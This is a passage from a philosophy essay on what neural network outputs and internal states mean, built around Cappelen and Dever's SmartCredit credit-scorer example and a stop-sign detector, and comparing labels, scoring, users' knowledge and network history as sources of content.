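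Success with a probe is also less informative than it looks. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a state can contain useful information in a usable form while the rest of the system ignores it. They also note that correlation alone doesn't determine what a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If correlation were enough, they would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture all at once.

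Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing or removing that state and observing the output. In the simple detector, a red Porsche scores 20 − 30 = −10, so the detector does not fire. If someone switches on the input for yellow, the score rises to 10 and the detector fires. Switching on the third input, for vehicles missing from the list, changes nothing. This is good evidence that the detector responds to colour and not to novelty. But this test was possible only because the detector has separate inputs for colour and novelty, and a camera-based network has no input for novelty to switch on.

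Freiesleben requires both kinds of evidence before saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and changing it must change the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. These two kinds of evidence do not always agree. In the bracket networks, Li and colleagues used only strings of the training kind to look for components that tracked where a string had closed more brackets than it had opened. Networks with such components usually went on to follow the nesting rule when tested on a new kind of string.

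Li and colleagues then disabled the components' selective activity. Networks with one type of component followed the nesting rule less well afterwards, as expected. Networks with another, more common type followed it better, so that component had been interfering with the rule it predicted. On familiar strings the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, so an experimenter who tested only those strings would have concluded that the components hardly mattered.

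Probing and intervention both start from a category that someone has chosen, because a probe needs labels and an intervention needs a guess about what a state does. Some newer methods extract recurring patterns of activity without labels, but a person still has to decide what each pattern stands for, and the number of patterns found depends on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues argue that this need not be a fault, because a network may have no single correct division into parts, only divisions that suit different purposes.

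The researcher can therefore miss a category that nobody has proposed, as happened with local shape in the dispute over texture. A thorough study would presumably find more such categories, and it could establish that the CoinRun actor responds to whatever lies to the right and its critic to the wall. These findings would describe the response category more precisely, but to say that the critic is mistaken at a wall with no coin, we need a standard that its internal states don't supply. One candidate is the critic's function, which is to predict points, and a bare wall yields no points.

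## A credit scorer and a stop sign detector: choosing by labels, scoring and use

The CoinRun critic has a function because people built it to predict points and scored its predictions. Engineers score most manufactured detectors during training, and Cappelen and Dever think this can explain what the detectors' signals mean. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that a bank uses to assess loan applicants. Given the records of an applicant named Lucie, it prints "Lucie is high risk". The English wording does not settle what the output means. Cappelen and Dever (2024) stress in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a system could use our words to express contents of its own.

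Their 2021 book tries out many philosophical theories on such systems, and Mścisławski (2022) notes this breadth in a review, *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*. For "high risk", they start from Kripke's theory of names, which is separate from the puzzle about "plus". On this theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because someone once gave him that name and later speakers picked it up from earlier speakers, so people today refer to him even if most of what they believe about him is false. People can similarly anchor a word such as "gold" to samples, much as Putnam described for "water".

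People do the anchoring by pointing at things and intending to name them, and SmartCredit can do neither. Cappelen and Dever treat pointing and intending as the human version of a more general process, which they find in scoring. SmartCredit's makers collected past applicants' records with labels for high risk, compared the network's outputs with the labels, and adjusted its weights to improve the score. On this proposal, the output means "high risk" because the makers scored it against cases labelled for high risk. How the network computes the output doesn't affect this meaning, and the output can still be wrong about a new applicant.

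The proposal doesn't yet exclude the credit scorer's version of G, "high risk, or not among the training cases", which leads to the same labels and scores. Something has to make the labels mean high risk rather than G. It could be what the labelled cases have in common or what the person who labelled them meant.

### Three mislabelled people

Cappelen and Dever imagine that three people, A, B and C, are labelled "high risk" by mistake. If the output means what all the positive cases share, it cannot mean "high risk", because A, B and C are not high risk. It could mean "high risk or one of A, B and C", which fits every label.

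Requiring only that most of the positive cases share the property doesn't select "high risk" over its rivals, because a rule that allows "high risk" to contradict three labels allows other categories to do so too. Let D be someone whom the makers rightly labelled high risk. "High risk or A, but not D" contradicts the labels of B, C and D, so it fits the labels exactly as well as "high risk" does. A rule about what the cases share therefore needs some measure of simplicity, whether or not the labels contain mistakes.

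If the output instead means what the labeller meant, A, B and C are mistakes, and would be even if there were three hundred of them. This rule also excludes G, because no labeller had it in mind.

The two rules disagree most when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a labeller wrongly believes that nobody on a certain street repays loans, and marks everyone who lives there "high risk". "High risk or living on that street" is a short description that fits all the labels, so the rule about shared properties probably selects it. If so, SmartCredit makes no error when it marks an applicant from the street "high risk", even one who has always paid on time. It does make an error if we go by the labeller's intention, and that seems the better verdict, because a labeller who learned the facts would presumably withdraw the labels, whereas a trainer who deliberately marked a hundred yellow vans "yes"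 would not. The labels might look equally consistent in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart by counting labels.

Training sets can also include invented cases. An engineer might make up an applicant with a small income and large debts, and label the record "high risk". No such person exists, so the real applicants can't share a property with them. If the shared property belonged to the records instead, SmartCredit's output would be about records and not people, just as the Porsche detector's signal might be about patterns on its sensor. Appealing to the labeller's intention avoids this problem, because the labeller meant that anyone with such a record would be high risk.

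The rule leaves us to explain why the labeller's words mean "high risk". The labeller also learned the phrase from a limited number of cases, and Kripke's sceptic can suggest that it always meant "high risk, or not yet assessed by this bank". The original problem therefore arises again for the labeller. Whether that matters depends on what we want the rule to explain. It doesn't explain how anything in nature comes to have content, and it can't be applied to frogs, which have no labeller. But we can explain the markings on a fuel gauge by what its designer meant without having a theory of the designer's mind, and the same sort of explanation may be all we need for a bank's software.

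In practice, intentions can settle the content only if we know whose they are and they are definite enough. A database might label a borrower "high risk" automatically after three missed payments, so that nobody meant anything about that particular borrower. The person who set up the database may have meant "unlikely to repay", while the labels record missed payments. If there are several labellers, they may understand the phrase differently.

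### Bitcoin speculators and a low score

Cappelen and Dever also offer a more exact rule, on which the output means the simplest property with a reliably low score. The score measures error, so a lower one is better. Let p be the probability that SmartCredit gives to "high risk" for an applicant, and let y be 1 if the applicant belongs to the category we are considering and 0 if not. Two common measures of error for a single applicant are

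squared error = (p − y)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to the right answer)

We then average over all the applicants. The log loss punishes confident mistakes more heavily, and it has no upper limit.

Bitcoin speculators are another of their hard cases. The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 do not speculate, and for each of them SmartCredit gives the right answer about high risk a probability of 0.95. It gives each of the other 100, who are bitcoin speculators, a 0.99 probability of being high risk, and half of them are. The last column of the table is for the case where someone has labelled all 1,000 correctly for high risk.

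| Candidate content | Mean squared error | Mean log loss | Labels it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0 |
| Bitcoin speculator or high-risk other | 0.002 | 0.047 | 50 |

The disjunctive category fits the outputs much better on both measures because it contains exactly the applicants, out of the 1,000, to whom SmartCredit gives a probability above one half. It is therefore coextensive with the response category on these applicants. A rule that selects the category closest to the outputs will always favour the response category, and only the simplicity requirement counteracts this.

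The rule doesn't specify which comparison to make. The two error columns compare the outputs with each category, but one could compare each category with the labels instead. "High risk" then fits better, because it contradicts no label and its rival contradicts fifty. This reading keeps the content clearly distinct from the response category. However, it helps only if the training cases included speculators, since otherwise the two categories tie on every label. The three mislabelled people also become a problem again, because the category that lists them by name fits the labels perfectly. Log loss can't help here, because a category gives a definite yes or no, so a single wrong label would make its loss infinite.

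When we compare the network's outputs with the categories, A, B and C matter only if the network has memorised them. The category with the three names fits better if the network gives each of them a 0.95 probability of being high risk, while "high risk" fits better if it gives each of them 0.05.

We also need to know how low a score must be to pass. Against "high risk", SmartCredit has a mean squared error of 0.051 and a log loss of 0.277. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25 and 0.693, so SmartCredit is a fairly good detector of high risk, even counting its errors on the speculators. If the pass mark for squared error is 0.1, both categories pass and the simpler one wins. If it is 0.01, only the disjunctive category passes. The choice of measure can matter too. If SmartCredit gave the speculators 0.999 instead of 0.99, its squared error against "high risk" would rise only to 0.052, but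 its log loss would rise to 0.392.

The score also depends on who applies. If q is the share of speculators among the applicants, then

mean squared error against "high risk" = 0.0025 + 0.4876q

With a pass mark of 0.01, "high risk" passes as long as speculators make up less than about 1.5 per cent of applicants. If a bank ran the same network at a branch with few speculators and a branch with many, its output would mean "high risk" at the first and something else at the second. The word "reliably" is presumably meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if someone specifies the range of applicants over which the score has to stay low.

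A shorter description in English proves little about which category is simpler, as Goodman showed with "green" and the longer definition of "grue". So "high risk" may not be simpler than "bitcoin speculator or high-risk other", even though it is shorter. If we measure simplicity by the shortest program that could sort the applicants using their records, a program for the disjunctive category can put all the speculators in one pile. A program for "high risk" has to separate the fifty who will repay from the fifty who won't, which may take many more lines. By that measure, the disjunctive category could be the simpler of the two as well as the better fit.

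Nikhil Mahant, reviewing Cappelen and Dever's book for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, says it makes "high-level, framework observations" about how an account of such contents should go. That description fits this rule, which lists what ought to matter but cannot be used to settle the speculators' case without a pass mark and a measure of simplicity.

### What users could learn

When the score and simplicity leave a tie, Cappelen and Dever take SmartCredit's output to mean whatever would give its users the most knowledge. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows most. SmartCredit may not know anything, so they count the knowledge of the people who interpret it.

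If we simply count what users would know, the disjunctive category does better again. A bank that takes the outputs to be about high risk gets 900 dependable answers about applicants who aren't bitcoin speculators. Of its 100 answers about speculators, 50 are false and 50 are true by luck, since SmartCredit does no better than a coin toss for them. If the bank takes the outputs to be about "bitcoin speculator or high-risk other", all 1,000 answers are true, and none seems to be true by luck.

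To recover "high risk" as the category, we have to weigh knowledge by its usefulness. A lender needs to know who will repay, and learning that Lucie is either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk applicant of some other kind doesn't help much. But the bank may also have a compliance office that must interview everyone who speculates in bitcoin and everyone else who is likely to default, and the disjunctive category is the useful one for that office.

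Cappelen and Dever recognise that content then depends partly on what users plan to do. The same sheet of paper might be wrong about Lucie when the lending department reads it and right when the compliance office does. This may be tolerable for software, which people put to different uses, but it is awkward for Lucie, because if she complains that the sheet contains an error, the bank can answer that this depends on who is reading it.

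The tie-breaker can also make a bad detector of one thing count as a good detector of another. Suppose a credit scorer predicts defaults badly but flags almost everyone under thirty and almost nobody older. Its users could learn a lot from it about applicants' ages. If that decided what the system detects, it would be an excellent age detector rather than a bad credit scorer. Cappelen and Dever can block this conclusion by insisting that the makers scored it for high risk and that knowledge only breaks ties. They can also point out that users who think the output is about risk learn nothing about age. But this second reply relies on what users take the output to mean, and they may be mistaken.

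People can also learn from things that have no content. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that large language models can't plausibly have those intentions. It still allows that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs. The argument concerns language models, but a similar point applies to credit scorers. We can work out a tree's age by counting its rings, though the rings have no content that could be wrong. So even if users would learn a great deal by reading a signal in a certain way, that isn't enough to show that the signal has that meaning.

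### Why should scoring fix content at all?

In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever consider a pet rock's owner who claims that the rock is saying that it is snowing. Asked why, the owner replies that rocks get their content in their own way, from the position of their quartz crystals. This reply is unconvincing, and anyone who ties content to scoring needs to give some reason to think that scoring is a better candidate than quartz crystals for determining content.

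Cappelen and Dever suggest that causal chains fix what a name refers to because we use names to gather and pass on information about distant things. Names serve this purpose better when causal chains fix their reference than they would if speakers' descriptions did. One can say something similar about SmartCredit, but not about the quartz in a pet rock, which nobody uses to find out about the weather. Banks use SmartCredit to find out about risk, and its makers fit it for that use by scoring it against labels for risk.

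On this view, scoring fixes what SmartCredit's output means, according to a theory of content, and a higher principle about knowledge explains why that theory is the right one for SmartCredit. Cappelen and Dever accept that one can then ask why the higher principle is correct, and so on without end. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that such an endless chain of dependence makes sense. The principle about knowledge could just be a general theory of content, from which narrower theories about names or credit scorers follow. Eklund also remarks that philosophers did not need AI to see that theories based on human history may be too narrow, since the Swampman thought experiment had already given them reason to think so.

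In the bitcoin case, if the principle about knowledge only explains why scoring fixes content, a change in one department's plans need not change what SmartCredit's output means. If the principle is a general theory of content, those plans bear on the content directly. Cappelen and Dever seem to use knowledge in this direct way when they break a tie between two categories, which supports Eklund's reading.

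### From Oslo to Austin

A bank can copy a trained network in seconds. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone emailing one from Oslo to Austin. On a theory modelled on Kripke's, the copy inherits its content from the original even though nobody in Austin trained or scored it, just as people alive today can refer to Aristotle without having met him.

The comparison with names is imperfect because a file has no intentions. For Kripke, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it as earlier speakers did, and someone who calls a pet pig "Aristotle" has started a new chain. Copying the weights is a natural substitute for the intention, because it explains why the network in Austin responds as it does. If a random number generator happened to produce the same file, the resulting network would behave identically but, like Swampman, would have no history to give its output content.

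Suppose, however, that the Austin office has the compliance department's interests and the Oslo office has the lender's. The chain of copies gives both networks the same content, while knowledge maximisation may give them different contents. Someone who holds both principles has to say which takes priority. If knowledge maximisation only breaks ties, the original scoring could determine as much of the content as it can and local users the rest, so the content would be partly inherited and partly local.

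Copies of a network may not even be the same on the inside. Cappelen and Dever ask whether two copies on computers of different power count as internal duplicates, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside or outside it. The answers matter little for a theory on which history determines content.

Networks can also change while in use. Cappelen and Dever discuss a cancer detector that drifts. To fill in their case, suppose a hospital keeps updating the detector, and over the years it comes to respond to a harmless kind of cyst. If the original scoring fixes the detector's content, it has become steadily worse at detecting cancer, but if recent use fixes the content, it may have become rather good at detecting cysts. The doctors would surely want the first description, and the labeller's intention supports it, as long as whoever labels the new scans is still trying to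 label them for cancer.

Sometimes the owners change the scoring on purpose, as with the bank that first trained a program to pick out defaults and then retrained it on what its verdicts cost. Suppose, to invent some figures again, that the bank earns £5,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £50,000 on a default. A loan with a 10 per cent chance of default has an expected value of

0.9 × £5,000 − 0.1 × £50,000 = −£500

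so the retrained program should flag it. If it flags 100 such loans, about ninety of the borrowers would have repaid. As a default detector, the program is wrong about all ninety. It is wrong about them as a detector of costly defaults too, because they would not have defaulted at all. But if its signal means "not worth lending to", it is right every time. Knowing that the bank scored the program on costs leaves us with a choice between "costly default" and "bad bet", although a reasonable guess about what the bank wanted favours the second.

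It is also unclear when the content changes. After the first update under the new scoring, the program responds almost as it did before. If the current scoring determines the content, then the content has already changed, and some verdicts that were errors a moment ago are now correct. If the whole history counts, the change comes later, and it is hard to see why it would come at one update rather than the next. Perhaps for a while there is no fact about which of the two contents the program has.

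### What the inside might contribute

The retrained program might still have an inner state that tracks the chance of default, and retraining might have changed only how high that chance must be before the program flags a loan. It would then be natural to say that the inner state means the same as before and only the output has a new meaning. Or retraining might have changed everything. A theory based only on how people score the outputs cannot distinguish these cases.

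Cappelen and Dever are externalists, so they think content depends partly on things outside the system. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that inspecting a system's inner workings may not settle whether its outputs are meaningful, but adds that we can't ignore those workings altogether, because externalism gives outside features only some role. Grindrod also separates theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words do, and argues that language models can use words meaningfully because the models depend on a language that already exists. If that carries over to SmartCredit, the printed words "high risk" could owe their meaning largely to English, even if SmartCredit has no inner state with the same meaning.

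Scoring does little to fix the content of such inner states anyway, because engineers label applicants and score verdicts but do not label the thousands of intermediate values that a network computes on the way. Williams and colleagues list several things that might fix the content of these values, including their relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and one another. One family of theories appeals to structure. On such a theory, if SmartCredit's inner states formed a line that matched the order of the applicants from safest to riskiest, positions along the line could represent degrees of risk. But the line could also match other properties. If riskier applicants also tended to be younger, for example, it would match age nearly as well.

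Interventions have a related problem. One method, iterative null space projection, removes from a network's states whatever a simple classifier could use to predict a property, so that researchers can see how the outputs change. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's argument that the method cannot separate the content researchers have in mind from other content mixed up with it. If speculating in bitcoin and being high risk go together in the data, removing the traces of one will damage those of the other. The method therefore helps least with nearly coextensive categories, which the bank most needs to separate.

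A detector's internal workings still matter. Suppose one credit scorer estimates an applicant's income and debts, while another looks up the applicant's address in a long table, and both give the same verdict on every applicant. If scoring and use determine content, both scorers' outputs have the same content. That is probably right for the outputs, since the bank acts on them in the same way. But it would be odd to say that the second scorer represents anything about debt.

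### Does S keep matching stop signs?

StopSignDetector's light responds to S, a property as obscure to people as the invisible patterns in Ilyas's experiments. Cappelen and Dever argue that if the network really detects S, its training gives us no reason to expect S to keep matching stop signs.

As a claim about logic, this is correct, and it is the same point as the 64 ways to sort six new vehicles. But if it showed that we have no reason to expect the match to continue, it would also show that we have no reason to expect the next emerald to be green. We normally think a good record gives some reason to expect more of the same, even if Goodman's riddle makes it hard to say why. Engineers also have experience with other networks. If hundreds of networks of the same design have done well with new photographs, that is a reason to expect this one to do so, whatever S turns out to be.

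A test on new photographs gives a better reason. Suppose that there is a large collection of photographs and that, after training has ended, an engineer picks 1,000 of them at random and the light responds correctly to every one. If the network were wrong about a share e of the collection, the chance of this happening would be about

(1 − e)^1000

For e = 0.003 this is about 5 per cent. So the network is probably wrong about no more than three photographs in a thousand, and we can conclude this without knowing what S is or whether it is natural. Rivals like "stop sign, or not among the photographs tested" don't undermine this conclusion, because the network's response to each photograph is fixed once training ends, and a random choice is very unlikely to pick only photographs it gets right.

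The calculation does not apply to photographs from outside the collection. Next winter's snow-covered signs are like the emeralds that nobody can dig up before t. If S depends on red light reflected from an octagon, it should continue to correlate with stop signs for as long as road authorities use the same design. If it depends on the cameras the photographers happened to use, the correlation may end as soon as the cameras change. Cappelen and Dever are right that we cannot tell from the training record alone which is the case. To find out, someone has to study S or test the network in the new conditions.

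Knowing the signal's content would not help with this, because a detector whose signal means "stop sign" may still miss a snow-covered stop sign. The argument therefore gives us a good reason to test detectors, but no reason to prefer one content over another.

### Contents we have no word for

If the light does mean S, no human language has a word for its content. Cappelen and Dever call such contents alien. In their example of how one might arise, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why, so researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else into a network. The network identifies a crucial factor and flags a few instances: some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds, a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might fit none of our categories, in which case we would hardly know what we were looking for.

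Eklund thinks contents of this sort are only mildly strange. They are like "grue", which belongs to the same logical category as "green" even if we find it hard to use. Eklund finds it rather obvious that a language could have simple words for such properties, and thinks some human language may already have words that would look like "grue" to us. Languages without subjects and predicates, or without anything that could be true or false, would be stranger. A detector's signal need not be strange in either of these ways, as long as it applies one category to whatever is in front of it.

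If Eklund is right about this, we can't dismiss G or S as contents merely because they are odd. A theory has to explain why this detector's signal doesn't have them. Scoring gives a reason for StopSignDetector, because its makers labelled photographs for stop signs and had never heard of S. But nobody labelled anything for the crucial factor in the lifespan network, because nobody knew about it, so neither the labels nor the labellers' intentions can make the output mean that factor.

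Eklund also mentions the more sceptical response that AI systems may have no contents, and that we talk as if they do because it is useful. We would then not have to choose between "stop sign" and S, but every error the network made would be an error only by our standards. Many people would probably accept that description of a device whose makers wanted it to find stop signs.

Cappelen and Dever hope that people could learn alien contents by deferring to the network. They imagine introducing a word, "gloobish", which could be short for "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". But then we would understand it no better than a word in a language we cannot read. They would prefer the word to take on the network's own content, so that if the network is picking out a property P, "gloobish" means P. This requires the network to have a definite content already.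 If we identify P by seeing what makes the light flash, "gloobish" will apply to everything that sets it off, including anything the network flags by mistake.
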